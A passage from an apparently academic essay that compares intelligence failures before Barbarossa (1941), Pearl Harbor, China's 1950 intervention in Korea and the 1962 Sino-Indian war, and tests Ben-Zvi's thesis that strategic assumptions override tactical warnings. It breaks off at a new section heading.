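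Stalin's orders on 21 June are better evidence of doubt. At about 2 p.m. he told the general in charge of the Moscow district to bring the city's anti-aircraft defences to 75 per cent readiness. At 5 p.m. he ordered party secretaries across Moscow to stay at their posts. At 8:50 p.m. Zhukov and Marshal Semyon Timoshenko, the defence commissar, came to his office with a draft order to put the border troops on alert. Zhukov wrote in his memoirs, as quoted by Gateway to Russia, that Stalin "immediately agreed" after hearing about a deserter. But according to Kotkin's timetable, they did not leave with the signed order until 10:20 p.m., an hour and a half after they arrived.

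The order, Directive Number 1, warned that a surprise German attack was possible on 22 or 23 June. It told the troops to occupy their firing positions secretly during the night, and to disperse and camouflage their aircraft before dawn. They were also to avoid provocative action and do nothing further without specific instructions. The text Kotkin quotes is an alert, although he calls it an order for full-scale mobilisation. Most of the front-line units it was meant for never received it, because German troops had already crossed the border and sabotaged Soviet communications.

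On the last evening, Stalin did reassess slightly. He stopped dismissing an immediate attack and admitted that one was possible, but he kept his belief about Hitler. Mallinson (2021) writes that when aides woke him to report the invasion, he insisted that Hitler could not be responsible and that German generals must be making a show of force. He had formed this idea during the invasion of Poland in 1939. When German units crossed the agreed line there, Hitler ordered them back at Stalin's insistence, which angered their commanders, and Stalin concluded that Hitler was a reliable partner with an unruly army. Ben-Zvi's finding fits the months when a change of mind would have been most useful, but it is too absolute for the final hours.

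### Deception and the fear of provocation

Whaley thought that the Germans had deceived Stalin. Their first cover story was that the troops near the Soviet border were on manoeuvres for the invasion of Britain. Ziemke's *Stalin Deceived* describes two operations, Shark and Harpoon, that the German high command added in February 1941 to simulate preparations to invade Britain from France and Norway. Murphy found two letters from Hitler to Stalin in published Russian sources. In them Hitler wrote that he was moving troops east to protect them from British bombing and to conceal the coming invasion of Britain, and he gave his word of honour that Germany would not attack. HistoryNet reports that Murphy considers these letters, the second dated 14 May, the main reason Stalin did not accept that Germany would attack. Steury grants that some people may doubt the letters are genuine, but thinks they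 are hard to dismiss.

The dates count against deception as the main cause of Stalin's belief that Hitler would avoid a two-front war. Stalin based this belief on the First World War and on Germany's need for supplies, and Haslam describes him as trusting his own logic over his agents' reports. The stories about invading Britain helped sustain the belief by suggesting another German plan for 1941, but the Germans did not have to create it. Whaley's case for deception is stronger for Stalin's expectation of an ultimatum. Hitler's record might have led Stalin to expect demands anyway, but the planted reports specified the demands and offered an explanation for the German buildup. Hitler's letters are the least convincing explanation, because Stalin was famously suspicious and a promise from Hitler would have meant little to him unless he already thought Hitler had good reasons to keep it.

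The rival explanation is that Stalin saw the danger but feared setting off a war while his army was unready. Betts writes that Stalin had abundant warning and thought he could avert the attack by avoiding defensive measures that might look provocative. Molotov later defended the policy, saying that the leadership knew war was coming and that acting on the warnings would have given Hitler an excuse to attack sooner (quoted in INSS's *Sudden Attack*, a review of a book by Bar-Joseph). If this explanation is right, Stalin chose the wrong policy, but his estimate of Germany may have been reasonable.

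This account is harder to accept as a rival to Ben-Zvi's because it also depends on a strategic assumption.

Caution of this kind could avert an attack only if Hitler had not yet decided on one. Stalin thought Hitler had not, because of his own beliefs about Britain, the ultimatum and the German generals. Molotov claimed only that caution delayed the war, which could be true even if Hitler had already decided to attack, but Molotov was defending his own conduct after a catastrophe.

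Directive Number 1 is further evidence against the provocation account. It ordered units to camouflage and disperse their aircraft while avoiding provocation, so Stalin evidently accepted that they could do both, and they could have done so weeks earlier. Fear of provocation explains why he kept troops out of their firing positions much better than it explains why he left aircraft exposed on their airfields.

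Bar-Joseph offers the best comparison, between Stalin and his own generals. They too wanted to put off the war until 1942, but from May they asked for measures to meet the threat, and Stalin refused the great majority of these requests. If they shared his fear but still wanted to act, the difference probably lay in how likely they thought an attack was. The comparison is imperfect, since Zhukov gave his account after the war and would not have carried the blame if an alert had started a war. Kotkin adds that even on the last evening the two commanders presumed that Stalin had better information.

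Bar-Joseph traces Stalin's refusal to his personality, especially his paranoia and taste for conspiracy theories. The INSS review objects that his personality would then also have to explain why he listened eagerly to intelligence after the invasion. Haslam puts more weight on the small circle around Stalin, whose members were afraid to question his basic assumptions because he shot people who did. Stalin had also recalled and executed many of his best foreign intelligence officers, so he had no contact with his agents in London throughout 1940. This fear and the loss of these officers explain better than personality alone why Stalin still held a belief in June that had been reasonable in January.

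Scholars disagree about whether a better estimate would have changed much. Gorodetsky finds it hard, even with hindsight, to devise a safe alternative for Stalin, and thinks a pre-emptive strike would at best have softened the blow. Anderson replies that Stalin had more options, since he had caused some of his own difficulties with Britain by demanding that it recognise his annexation of the Baltic states. Neither argument applies to the smaller measures in Directive Number 1. If Stalin had issued it a few days earlier, it would have reached the border units before the Germans cut their communications, and many of the aircraft would have been dispersed and camouflaged when the attack began.

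## Pearl Harbor, December 1941

At about 7:55 a.m. on Sunday, 7 December 1941, aircraft from six Japanese carriers began bombing the American Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, and nearby airfields. They killed about 2,400 people and sank or damaged all eight battleships in the harbour. The two countries were at peace. Japan had planned to announce a break in relations at 1 p.m. in Washington, which was 7:30 a.m. in Hawaii according to the Roberts Commission, an official inquiry that reported in January 1942. Japanese diplomats delivered the note late.

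No single person decided for the United States as Stalin did for the Soviet Union. The main figures in Washington were President Franklin Roosevelt, Secretary of State Cordell Hull, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, and the heads of the Army and Navy, General George Marshall and Admiral Harold Stark. In Hawaii, Admiral Husband Kimmel commanded the fleet and General Walter Short commanded the Army garrison, whose task was to protect the fleet in harbour. These men saw different intelligence and did not all agree about Japan.

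### Three beliefs about a Japanese attack

Most Americans did not expect Japan to choose war with a stronger power, according to A. R. Northridge's CIA article *Pearl Harbor: Estimating Then and Now*. They were right to rate Japan's chances in a long war as low, since American officials had reliable evidence that it lacked the forces and the economy to defeat several great powers at once. But Japan's leaders could see the same weakness and decide to fight before their position got worse.

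Americans also underestimated the Japanese forces. Northridge lists common beliefs that the Japanese could only copy foreign weapons, that their industry could make nothing durable, and that their pilots had poor eyesight. Foreign officers who watched the war in China had seen accurate artillery, a powerful army air force, and large numbers of troops crossing difficult terrain. But they saw little of the Japanese navy, which fought no fleet actions there, so Americans had the least evidence about the force that would attack Hawaii.

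Officials expected any Japanese attack to come in Southeast Asia or the Philippines. Southeast Asia had the oil that Japan needed after Roosevelt froze its assets in July 1941, and the Philippines, then under American rule, lay beside Japan's sea route to that oil. In a memorandum of 5 November, Marshall and Stark told Roosevelt that by mid-December American aircraft and submarines in the Philippines would threaten any Japanese operation south of Formosa, now Taiwan. Japan therefore had a reason to attack the islands soon. Marshall already feared he would not finish reinforcing them in time, according to the Marshall Foundation's *So Little Time* (2014).

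The third belief was that the fleet at Hawaii deterred Japan and was hard to reach. Roosevelt had kept it there since the spring of 1940, partly to restrain Japan. But Marshall and Stark conceded in the same memorandum that the fleet was inferior to Japan's and could not launch an unlimited offensive in the western Pacific. Although it could not stop Japan's advance, it was strong enough to give Japan a reason to attack it first. Its safety depended on distance, because Japanese carriers would have to cross more than 3,000 miles of ocean unseen and refuel on the way. Many naval officers also thought the harbour was too shallow for torpedoes dropped from aircraft.

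Some officers did not share this confidence. Copple notes that in American war games the team playing Japan began by attacking Pearl Harbor with carrier aircraft. On 30 December 1940 Rear Admiral Claude Bloch, who commanded the naval district in Hawaii, warned the Navy's leaders that Japan's first attack would probably be an air strike there. The idea of such an attack was therefore familiar, but planning for one does not mean expecting it in a particular week.

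### Officials who disagreed about Japan

In 1975, Ben-Zvi published a typology of American preconceptions about Japan in 1940 and 1941. His 1987 book, *The Illusion of Deterrence*, develops it and assigns the main officials to three approaches. Stimson, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau, and Stanley Hornbeck, the State Department's senior adviser on the Far East, took a "global" approach. Roosevelt and Joseph Grew, the ambassador in Tokyo, were "pragmatic", and Hull was "idealistic".

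Stimson and Hornbeck thought Japan would back down if the United States was firm, which made economic pressure look fairly safe. Grew was less sure. The journalist A. T. Steele had argued that firmness was the safest policy and that its risks were smaller than Americans supposed. In *Grew on the Requirements of American Policy Toward Japan*, Grew agreed with much of what Steele wrote but thought this claim serious enough to need careful study. In early November 1941 he warned Washington that Japan might fight rather than yield to pressure, and might do so very suddenly. Hull judged Japan mainly by whether it would accept general principles of international conduct, and he doubted its promises.

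It is hard to speak of one American strategic assumption, because officials disagreed about how close war was. In *The Outbreak and Termination of the Pacific War* (1978), Ben-Zvi wrote that American policy makers tended to discount tactical indicators that contradicted their view of Japan's strength and willingness to take risks. Hornbeck fits this description. On 27 November he wrote in a memorandum that he would give odds of five to one against war with Japan by 15 December. But on the same day, Marshall's and Stark's staffs warned their commanders in the Pacific that hostilities might be close.

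The typology classifies officials by how they understood Japan and how they wanted to deal with it. They disagreed much less about where Japan would attack, which the typology does not cover. Grew and Hornbeck could argue about whether firmness would lead to war without either having to ask whether that war would begin in Hawaii.

### Who had which signs

By 1941 American codebreakers could read "Purple", the cipher in which Tokyo sent its most important diplomatic messages. The Army and Navy took alternate days decrypting the traffic and delivered the results daily to the president, the State Department and the service chiefs. But they were not reading the Japanese naval codes, so they relied on traffic analysis to locate Japanese warships, working out who was transmitting, and from where, without reading the messages.

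Admiral Kent Hewitt investigated the attack for the Navy in 1945. A section of his report, reproduced on ibiblio as *Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack*, states that Washington did not send Kimmel the diplomatic decrypts, although Stark based some of his warnings on them. Kimmel's own codebreakers could not supply this intelligence because the Navy had told them to concentrate on Japanese naval communications. Kimmel had asked for immediate word of every important development, and Washington had assured him he would get it.

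| Sign | Who had it in Washington | Who had it in Hawaii |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September: Tokyo asks its consul in Honolulu to report ships by area of the harbour | Army and Navy intelligence, from 9 October | Nobody |
| 5–22 November: Tokyo sets deadlines for an agreement | The president, the State Department and the service chiefs | Nobody |
| 27 November: war warnings | Marshall's and Stark's staffs, who sent them | Kimmel and Short |
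| About 1 December: Japanese warships change call signs and the carriers stay silent | Navy intelligence | Kimmel |
| 1–3 December: Tokyo orders embassies and consulates to destroy codes | Army and Navy intelligence | Kimmel; Army intelligence heard that the Honolulu consulate was burning papers |
| 7 December: Tokyo orders its ambassadors to deliver a note at 1 p.m. | Army and Navy intelligence, that morning | Nobody before the attack |
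| 7 December, about 6:45 a.m.: an American destroyer attacks a submarine | Nobody before the attack | Kimmel, about 7:40 |
| 7 December, 7:02 a.m.: radar detects aircraft | Nobody before the attack | Two Army privates and a lieutenant |

The September message is the most controversial. Tokyo asked Consul-General Nagao Kita to divide the waters of Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which vessels lay in each. A pilot planning to bomb ships at their moorings would want this information. But Japanese consulates and agents reported on many ports, and in early November American translators read messages about ships at Seattle and about warships, airfields and aircraft at Manila. Navy officers in Washington thought the five areas were a way to shorten reports, or a sign of typical Japanese thoroughness.

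Colonel Rufus Bratton, who headed the Far Eastern section of Army intelligence, later testified that he had noticed unusual Japanese interest in Pearl Harbor. Navy colleagues, he said, reassured him that the fleet would be at sea by the time a crisis came. If he remembered accurately, the exchange fits Ben-Zvi's thesis, but he testified after the attack had made the purpose of the grid clear.

### By late November Washington expected war

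Stark's letters to Kimmel show how his view of the danger of war changed over about six weeks. On 16 October, after the Japanese cabinet resigned, he warned the fleets that Japan might attack the United States and Britain. The next day he told Kimmel privately, "I do not believe the Japanese are going to sail into us", and said he had toned down the warning. By 7 November he thought things were moving steadily towards a crisis. A week later he saw little hope that Saburo Kurusu, the special envoy Tokyo was sending, could bring the two governments together.

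Intercepted deadlines then added urgency. On 5 November the Navy translated an order from Tokyo to complete an agreement by the 25th. On 22 November the Army translated a message extending the deadline to the 29th, after which things were "automatically going to happen". On 24 November Stark warned that a surprise move "in any direction" was possible, including an attack on the Philippines or Guam. He later told the Naval Court of Inquiry that he had based the warning partly on the deadline. According to Stimson's diary, Roosevelt told his advisers on 25 November that Japan was likely to attack the United States, perhaps as soon as the following Monday.

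On 27 November Stark sent Kimmel and the commander of the Asiatic Fleet a message described in its opening line as "a war warning". The message, reproduced in the U.S. Navy's *Alert Message from Chief of Naval Operations* (1941), told them to expect an aggressive move within a few days, and named the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula (the narrow land between Thailand and Malaya) and possibly Borneo as targets for a landing. Stark was more certain of an attack, and more specific about where it would come, than he had been in his warning three days earlier, but he gave Kimmel no reason to think Pearl Harbor was a target.

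By December 1941 the most important decision-makers no longer believed that Japan would avoid war. Tactical indicators had helped to change their minds, contrary to Ben-Zvi's finding that the strategic assumption always prevailed. Hornbeck still held the belief, but he was not in charge of the Army or the Navy, so it does not explain why the fleet was unready. The belief had probably done more harm earlier in the year, when it made a hard line towards Japan look less dangerous than it was. Missing information does not explain that mistake, because Grew's warnings were available in Washington.

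### Why the Army prepared for sabotage

The War Department sent Short a separate warning on 27 November, printed in the National Archives' *Prologue to Pearl Harbor* (2018). The warning gave him competing instructions. Hostile action was possible at any moment, but the United States wanted Japan to commit "the first overt act". Short was to carry out reconnaissance and take any other measures he thought necessary, but without alarming civilians or revealing American intentions. He was also to tell as few officers as possible and report what he had done.

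The War Department's message to Short counts against the view that Roosevelt invited the attack. People who hold that view can point to the phrase about the first overt act, but in the next sentence the War Department told Short not to take it as a reason to jeopardise his defence, which a government that wanted to be attacked had no need to add.

Short chose the lowest of his three alert levels, which was against sabotage. More than a third of Hawaii's people were of Japanese descent, and many officers feared that some of them would help Japan. Guarding aircraft and installations would also alarm civilians less than moving guns and ammunition into position. Washington encouraged the concern about sabotage. The ibiblio page *The War Warning of November 27th* records that Stark's war warning mentioned orders to the mainland naval districts, Guam and Samoa to take measures against sabotage.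 Army officers in Washington sent Hawaii further messages about sabotage.

The measures against sabotage made an air attack more damaging. Aircraft were parked close together so that they would be easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb. Anti-aircraft crews did not have their ammunition beside the guns.

Short responded to the warning by alerting his command against sabotage. He assumed that Kimmel's forces were searching the sea for an approaching fleet, and Kimmel assumed that the Army was on full alert. Copple adds that the Navy withheld information from Army intelligence that could have made sabotage look like the smaller danger. Short reported his sabotage alert to Washington, but nobody told him that it was not enough, and Marshall later admitted that he had missed an opportunity to intervene. A shared assumption that an attack from outside would come somewhere else contributed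 to these errors, but poor orders and poor communication between the two services account for much of the result.

### The carriers, the codes and the last morning

Around 1 December the Japanese navy changed its radio call signs for the second time in about a month, much more often than usual. The American listeners had to work out again which ship was which, and they heard nothing from the main carriers. Kimmel's intelligence officer, Commander Edward Layton, told him he did not know where the carriers were. Kimmel asked, apparently half in jest, whether they could be rounding Diamond Head, a headland near Honolulu. Layton said he hoped someone would have sighted them first.

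Layton assumed that the carriers were still in Japanese waters, where ships in port could communicate by other means. He had reason to, because American listeners had lost track of them several times that year and no attack had followed. The Japanese also transmitted false traffic from shore to make the carriers seem to be at home. But the Americans could not have used radio intercepts to distinguish carriers in port from carriers crossing the Pacific under radio silence. Kimmel no longer knew where the carriers were, so he could not use their location to rule out an attack on Hawaii.

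Meanwhile, the ships and aircraft that the listeners could follow were moving south, as they had been for months. The listeners had reported Japanese air forces concentrating in Taiwan as early as 16 July, according to daily summaries from Pearl Harbor excerpted by the Naval History and Heritage Command. This evidence was accurate, as Japan was preparing to invade Southeast Asia and the Philippines and attacked both within hours of Pearl Harbor.

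On 3 December the Navy told Kimmel that Tokyo had ordered its posts in Hong Kong, Singapore, Batavia, Manila, Washington and London to destroy most of their codes. A government does this when it expects to lose its embassies, so the order was a strong sign of war. But the list of posts fitted an attack on the British and Dutch colonies and the Philippines. Kimmel did not pass the warning to Short.

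Tokyo had also arranged to put coded phrases in its weather broadcasts if relations with particular countries were about to break down. Copple writes that the Army kept its knowledge of this "winds" code from the Navy, but the U.S. Department of Defense's *West Wind Clear* contains the Navy's translation of the arrangement. The phrases stood for countries, so even a genuine broadcast would not have identified Pearl Harbor as a target.

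On 7 December American intelligence officers in Washington read Tokyo's order to deliver its final note at exactly 1 p.m., and some of them noticed that this would be early morning in Hawaii. Marshall sent a new warning to several Pacific commands around noon. The Army could not reach Hawaii by its own radio, so it used a commercial telegraph company, and Short received the message after the attack. Naval communications had also been limited; the Naval History and Heritage Command describes the link to Hawaii in 1940 as a single Morse channel through San Francisco.

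Outside Pearl Harbor, the destroyer *Ward* sank a small Japanese submarine at about 6:45 a.m. and reported it. The report took nearly an hour to reach Kimmel, who waited for confirmation because earlier submarine reports had been false. At 7:02 two Army privates at a radar station picked up a large group of aircraft. Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, an Army pilot on duty at the information centre, told them not to worry about it. A flight of American bombers was on its way from the mainland, and he believed they had detected it. Neither service told the other what it had found. By this time, even if the defenders had interpreted the signs correctly, they would have had less than an hour to get aircraft into the air and ammunition to the guns.

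### Did any sign point to Hawaii?

In January 1941 Grew telegraphed that a colleague from another embassy had heard from several sources that Japan planned a mass surprise attack on Pearl Harbor if trouble broke out. He added that "the plan seemed fantastic", according to the text printed by Futility Closet, a history website. Naval intelligence told Kimmel that it did not believe the rumour. Planning in Tokyo had barely begun, so the rumour may have been a lucky guess rather than a leak, and dismissing it may have been less stubborn than it now looks.

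In *The intelligence failure of Pearl Harbor*, David Kahn (1991), a historian of codebreaking, argues that American intelligence never had evidence of the coming attack on Hawaii, so the failure was one of collection rather than analysis. Wohlstetter thought that the Americans had the relevant material but lost it among the noise. The September message is the best test of the two views, since it concerned ships at Pearl Harbor and officials in Washington had read it two months before the attack.

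Kahn is right that the message did not mention an attack. It would have been useful to a navy preparing a raid, but also to one that wanted to know which ships might sail to defend the Philippines. Wohlstetter is also right that it was relevant, and an officer who already feared a raid could have found it alarming. At most, it could have made an attack on Pearl Harbor seem more likely, but it could not have shown that Japan had decided on one or when it would come.

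Later work has strengthened Kahn's case about collection. In 1983 a reviewer in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Remember Pearl Harbor* complained that two popular books on the attack relied too heavily on the old inquiries and neglected newly declassified intelligence records. Those records include Japanese naval messages that the Americans intercepted in 1941 but could not read. Navy analysts decrypted some of them in 1945 and 1946 and found references to the carrier force's preparations. If the Navy had read this code in time, as it partly did before Midway in June 1942, Kimmel might have learned much more than he could have from the September message.

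Missing information therefore explains most of the mistake about where Japan would attack. Analysts were right that it would strike south, which nearly every good source supported, but wrong to treat the southern attack as the whole plan. A more open-minded analyst might also have considered an attack on Hawaii, but he would have had little evidence for it. Northridge describes a university professor who predicted on 5 December, from newspapers and his knowledge of Asia, that Japan would attack that weekend and raid Hawaii to protect its operation against the Philippines. The story shows that someone could reach the right answer by reasoning, but people probably remember it only because he was right.

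Stubborn belief better explains why the fleet was thought safe. Bloch and the war games had shown how Japan could attack it, and Kimmel knew in December that war was close and that Japan's carriers were missing. Northridge describes an American military estimate from about this time that considered Japanese cruisers raiding ships in the Gulf of Panama but did not mention warships approaching Hawaii. Panama is much farther from Japan than Hawaii is, so distance alone cannot explain the omission.

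Kimmel did not have enough patrol aircraft to search in every direction for weeks, and he had sent some to Midway and Wake. Putting the fleet to sea might have been worse than leaving it in harbour, since ships sunk in deep water could not have been raised. But even without knowing where the Japanese carriers were, he and Short could have kept the radar running longer, dispersed the aircraft and put ammunition beside the guns. Kimmel did act against submarines, the danger he expected. After the war warning he ordered his ships to attack suspected hostile submarines near Hawaii, and on the morning of 7 December the *Ward* did so more than an hour before the first bombs fell.

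## China's attacks in Korea in 1950 and on India in 1962

In both wars, China surprised an opponent its soldiers had already fought. Chinese troops attacked South Korean and American units in late October 1950, a month before their main offensive, and they clashed with Indian troops in the Himalayas shortly before the attack on 20 October 1962. Stalin and Kimmel had no comparable evidence until the last hours before they were attacked.

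### Why Washington expected China to stay out of Korea

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950 and pushed the South Koreans and Americans back to the port of Pusan. General Douglas MacArthur led the United Nations forces from Far East Command, his headquarters in Tokyo. On 15 September he landed troops behind the North Koreans at Inchon. By the end of the month he had retaken Seoul, and the Americans had to decide whether to cross the 38th parallel, the old border, and unify Korea by force.

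Washington's strategic assumption was that a Soviet ally would invade a neighbour only on Soviet orders, and that the Soviet Union would give such orders only if it was ready for a world war. *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950* (Rose, 2001) finds this belief in a CIA paper of 19 June that described North Korea as a Soviet satellite with no initiative of its own. Six days later North Korea invaded the South, and no world war followed. This should have weakened the belief, but CIA analysts then applied it to China. On 8 September they judged that China was well able to intervene, but that doing so openly would require Soviet approval and a willingness to risk general war.

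On 3 October Zhou Enlai, the Chinese foreign minister, told the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, that China would intervene if American forces entered North Korea. Cohen (1988), in *The Chinese Intervention in Korea, 1950*, thinks historians have perhaps made too much of this warning. Panikkar had earlier sent a mild report, in which he mentioned that the Chinese knew American bombers could destroy their cities. American officials also assumed that China was already helping North Korea, so they thought Zhou was talking about how much more it would do.

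When the Americans crossed the parallel, China did not intervene at first. Analysts in Washington and Tokyo concluded that it had missed its best chance, while the North Korean army could still fight. They did not look closely at the possibility that China had not been ready. Cohen thinks this is the most likely explanation, since the North Korean defeat had apparently surprised Beijing, and China needed weeks to move troops north from the coast, where they had been preparing to invade Taiwan.

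On 12 October the CIA concluded that, unless the Soviet Union decided on global war, full Chinese intervention was "not probable in 1950". The agency was right that Moscow did not want such a war. Stalin had just asked Mao Zedong not to launch a large offensive against the Americans, for fear that it would bring the Soviet Union into the fighting. But the CIA wrongly assumed that Moscow's reluctance would keep Mao from intervening.

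Far East Command was also confident because its analysts had studied the North Korean defeat, largely by questioning prisoners, and found that divisions needing more than 200 tons of supplies a day had been getting as little as a tenth of that, mostly due to American air attacks. At Wake Island on 15 October, MacArthur told President Truman that if the Chinese tried to reach Pyongyang, the northern capital, there would be "the greatest slaughter". Cohen considers this faith in air power well founded. Rose puts more weight on arrogance and on a belief at headquarters that no Asian army would risk certain defeat by the United States. In *A Personal Perspective* (2002), Patton, who had worked on the subject until 1952, called Rose's article unbalanced and unjust to the analysts of the time.

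### Chinese prisoners and the November lull

Large Chinese units began crossing the Yalu River into Korea on 13 or 14 October. They attacked on 25 October, and prisoners taken that day told American interrogators of a sizable Chinese force. By 29 October, intelligence officers at X Corps, the American command in eastern Korea, were convinced that China was sending whole units into battle. Eighth Army, in the west, at first thought its Chinese prisoners were "fillers", individual replacements in North Korean units. On 30 October, MacArthur's intelligence chief, Major General Charles Willoughby, flew to X Corps, questioned 16 prisoners and pronounced them "stragglers".

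In Washington, the CIA accepted that some Chinese troops were in Korea but thought their purpose was limited. On 20 October, before the Americans had any prisoners, it had suggested that the troops were there to protect the hydroelectric plants on the Yalu, which supplied power to Manchurian industry. According to Cohen, the only evidence for this was one or two Chinese broadcasts. When Eighth Army reported that ten prisoners had separately described several Chinese divisions in Korea, the CIA included the report in its daily summary and repeated its theory about the power plants. Like Stalin's belief in German blackmail, the theory explained the presence of troops without implying a large attack. Edmund Clubb, director of the State Department's Office of Chinese Affairs, argued for three weeks that China had much larger aims.

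Prisoners proved to be the Americans' best source, although there were good reasons to be cautious about them. The Americans had few interpreters, and most prisoners were too frightened to speak freely until they reached interrogators at army level. China had also formed special units for its "volunteers", which hid the real organisation of its forces. It had used former Nationalist soldiers in the first attacks and held back its better troops.

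Far East Command did change its mind for a time. On 1–2 November the Chinese attacked an American regiment at Unsan and nearly annihilated one of its battalions. Brookings' *Catastrophe on the Yalu* says that Willoughby dismissed the battle as unimportant, but in reports from that period his command called Chinese intervention a "serious proximate threat" and warned that China could promptly send in 29 more divisions. MacArthur rejected the theory about the power plants, and he got more infantry replacements and permission to bomb the Yalu bridges. But his messages were contradictory. On 5 November he told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that he still did not believe China would enter the war in force.

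The Chinese then broke off their attack and disappeared into the hills. Their commander, Peng Dehuai, later wrote that he had wanted to look weak, make the enemy arrogant and lure him north. American commanders did conclude that they had beaten the Chinese. Information from prisoners, which had earlier alarmed Far East Command, now helped reassure it. Prisoners had been carrying less than two weeks' rations when they crossed the river, which suggested that bombing could starve the rest of the Chinese troops.

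In late November Far East Command expected to meet nine to 12 Chinese divisions, or at most 100,000 men. In fact 30 divisions, about 300,000 men, were in Korea. The Chinese had hidden them by marching and camouflaging with great discipline, and used no radios below regimental level. But American codebreakers had intercepted an order for 30,000 maps of Korea, which Army intelligence estimated was enough for 30 divisions.

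On 24 November, analysts in Washington concluded in a national estimate that China was more capable of a large offensive, but they saw no definite sign that it had decided on one. That same day, MacArthur began what he expected to be the final advance of the war. Within days the Chinese struck both Eighth Army and X Corps. Over the next two months, the United Nations forces retreated some 200 miles and lost Seoul for a second time.

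Washington's part in this meets the four-part test for Ben-Zvi's thesis fairly well. Officials held the belief about Soviet control before the war, received reports that contradicted it, and interpreted each one to fit it. A different estimate would also have mattered, because the Joint Chiefs had told MacArthur to advance only while there was no threat of major Chinese or Soviet intervention.

Far East Command fits the thesis less well because it raised the alarm in early November and then relaxed. By the end of the month it expected to fight the Chinese and thought it would win, so its main error was misjudging Chinese capabilities. Its analysts noted that a Chinese division had nine light howitzers and no trucks, while a North Korean division had 40 guns and 200 trucks. They pictured the Chinese as a larger but worse-equipped North Korean army and did not see that troops without trucks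 or heavy guns could slip around American positions at night. Cohen therefore objects to treating the failure as a wrong prediction about whether China would intervene. The harder problem was to judge what kind of intervention to expect and how well the Chinese would fight.

### India's forward posts

India and China disputed two parts of their Himalayan border. The western part was Aksai Chin, where China had opened a road between Xinjiang and Tibet in 1957. In the east, India claimed everything south of the McMahon Line. Under what it called the forward policy, India set up small posts in disputed territory, some of them in the gaps between Chinese posts. Mastro counts 43 Indian posts set up in the west in the three years before the war.

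The strategic assumption behind the policy dates from autumn 1961. In September Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru asked the Intelligence Bureau, the civilian agency headed by B. N. Mullik, for a report on China's intentions. In its paper of 26 September, quoted by the news site ThePrint, the Bureau said that the Chinese would move up to the line they claimed wherever India was absent but had kept away "where even a dozen men of ours are present". On 2 November Mullik argued at a meeting in Nehru's office that China was unlikely to use force against Indian posts even if it could. The army believed that China would use force to resist any attempt to take back territory it held. Those at the meeting decided to push troops forward, according to *The Henderson Brooks Report* (2020), a blog post on the army's secret inquiry into the defeat.

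Mullik's forecast had some basis. After two border clashes in 1959, Mao ordered Chinese troops to stop patrolling within 20 kilometres of their own line, and ThePrint notes that they did not resume until the summer of 1962. The Bureau saw Chinese soldiers avoiding contact and inferred that Indian posts kept them away. But the soldiers had orders to stay back whether or not Indians were present, so their restraint was poor evidence of how they would treat a new post.

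Mullik had also favoured a forward policy since early 1959, so his agency was judging the safety of something he already wanted. *Proximity or Sycophancy?* (Chaya, 2022) is more sympathetic to him. The Bureau had warned of China's aggressive aims as early as 1950, but Nehru had dismissed such warnings for years. The Bureau also had few means of collecting intelligence abroad. Mullik had seen his predecessor leave early after offending Nehru, and took care to be deferential. These accounts are compatible, because an agency can think a neighbour ambitious and still expect it to tolerate a few small posts.

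The army was divided. A declassified CIA study says that Nehru accepted the view of army leaders that outflanking Chinese posts was a safe way to apply pressure. But The Assam Tribune's *Nehru's forward policy proved disastrous* quotes the inquiry as finding that the government knew of serious shortages of men and equipment. The inquiry also found that Delhi overruled protests from Western Command, which had to set up many of the Indian posts. In excerpts published by NDTV (2014), it concluded that India had relied on a "believed lack of reaction from the Chinese" instead of on its own strength. The two officers who wrote the report had no access to the papers of the prime minister's office, so their report is more reliable on what the army received than on what Nehru believed.

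### From Dhola to the attack of 20 October

On 8 September 1962 about 600 Chinese soldiers surrounded Dhola, an Indian post in the east that the inquiry later placed north of the McMahon Line. Four days later the head of India's Eastern Command told his generals that the government wanted any intruders thrown out by force. On 10 October Chinese troops attacked Indian soldiers who had crossed the river near the post. China had now used force in response to an Indian advance, which Mullik had thought unlikely.

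The Indian government went ahead anyway. On 16 October, according to an American study excerpted in Frontline's *The CIA papers*, the defence minister, Krishna Menon, accepted an army proposal to make it official policy to evict the Chinese from both Aksai Chin and the east. Nehru apparently agreed, and on the 18th he told the American ambassador that India would keep up steady pressure in the west too. The general staff thought the plan would take two or three years to carry out, but China attacked in both areas on 20 October.

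This timetable is the best evidence that Indian leaders had not revised their belief, because a government that expected a major attack within days would not plan to spend years evicting the enemy. The case also meets the first two parts of the test. The Bureau had put the belief in writing a year earlier, and Mastro writes that Delhi consistently ignored Chinese warnings of retaliation across the McMahon Line.

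The belief explains why India provoked a stronger army better than why it lost. A better estimate might not have saved the Indian army. Nehru's official biographer, quoted by Chari in *Defence Reforms after 1962*, described troops rushed to the mountains without enough weapons, warm clothing or boots. China paused after its first attack, as it had in Korea, and when it attacked again in mid-November, the Indians still lost despite several weeks' warning. But if Delhi had dropped the belief in 1961, it could have chosen not to build the exposed posts, and even in early October 1962 it could have called off the evictions.

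### Judging what China would risk

American officials judged the risk to China largely by comparing military strength, which left out what Ben-Zvi saw as China's stronger motive. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said publicly that Chinese intervention would be "sheer madness". Mao was weighing the risks of war against those of staying out. On 4 August he had told the Chinese leadership that an American victory in Korea would threaten China. On 13 October the leadership decided to intervene even though Stalin had said he could not provide air cover. An analyst going by strength alone would have expected the loss of air cover to stop them.

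India's mistake was somewhat different. China was the stronger side in the Himalayas, so it ran less military risk there than in Korea, and Ben-Zvi does not list India among his examples of misjudged risk-taking. Indian leaders seem to have judged the danger by the size of their own effort, and saw little reason for China to go to war over a few soldiers at the end of long supply lines who could not threaten it. Whiting (1975) agrees that such small forces could hardly look like a strategic threat, and reports that Nehru did not at first believe that the policy risked war. He argues that China attacked because of how the situation looked from Beijing. China's leaders had also misread India's policy towards Tibet, and an Indian official who knew that policy would have found it hard to imagine China's fears.

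Hoffmann's study of Indian decision-making describes two opposing schools of thought on the 1962 war. One sees India as the victim of Chinese expansion, and the other holds that India provoked China. Nehru's government misjudged the danger under either interpretation. American officials in 1950 and Indian officials in 1962 gave too little thought to what China expected to lose if it did nothing.

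### Whether a first clash is a tactical indicator

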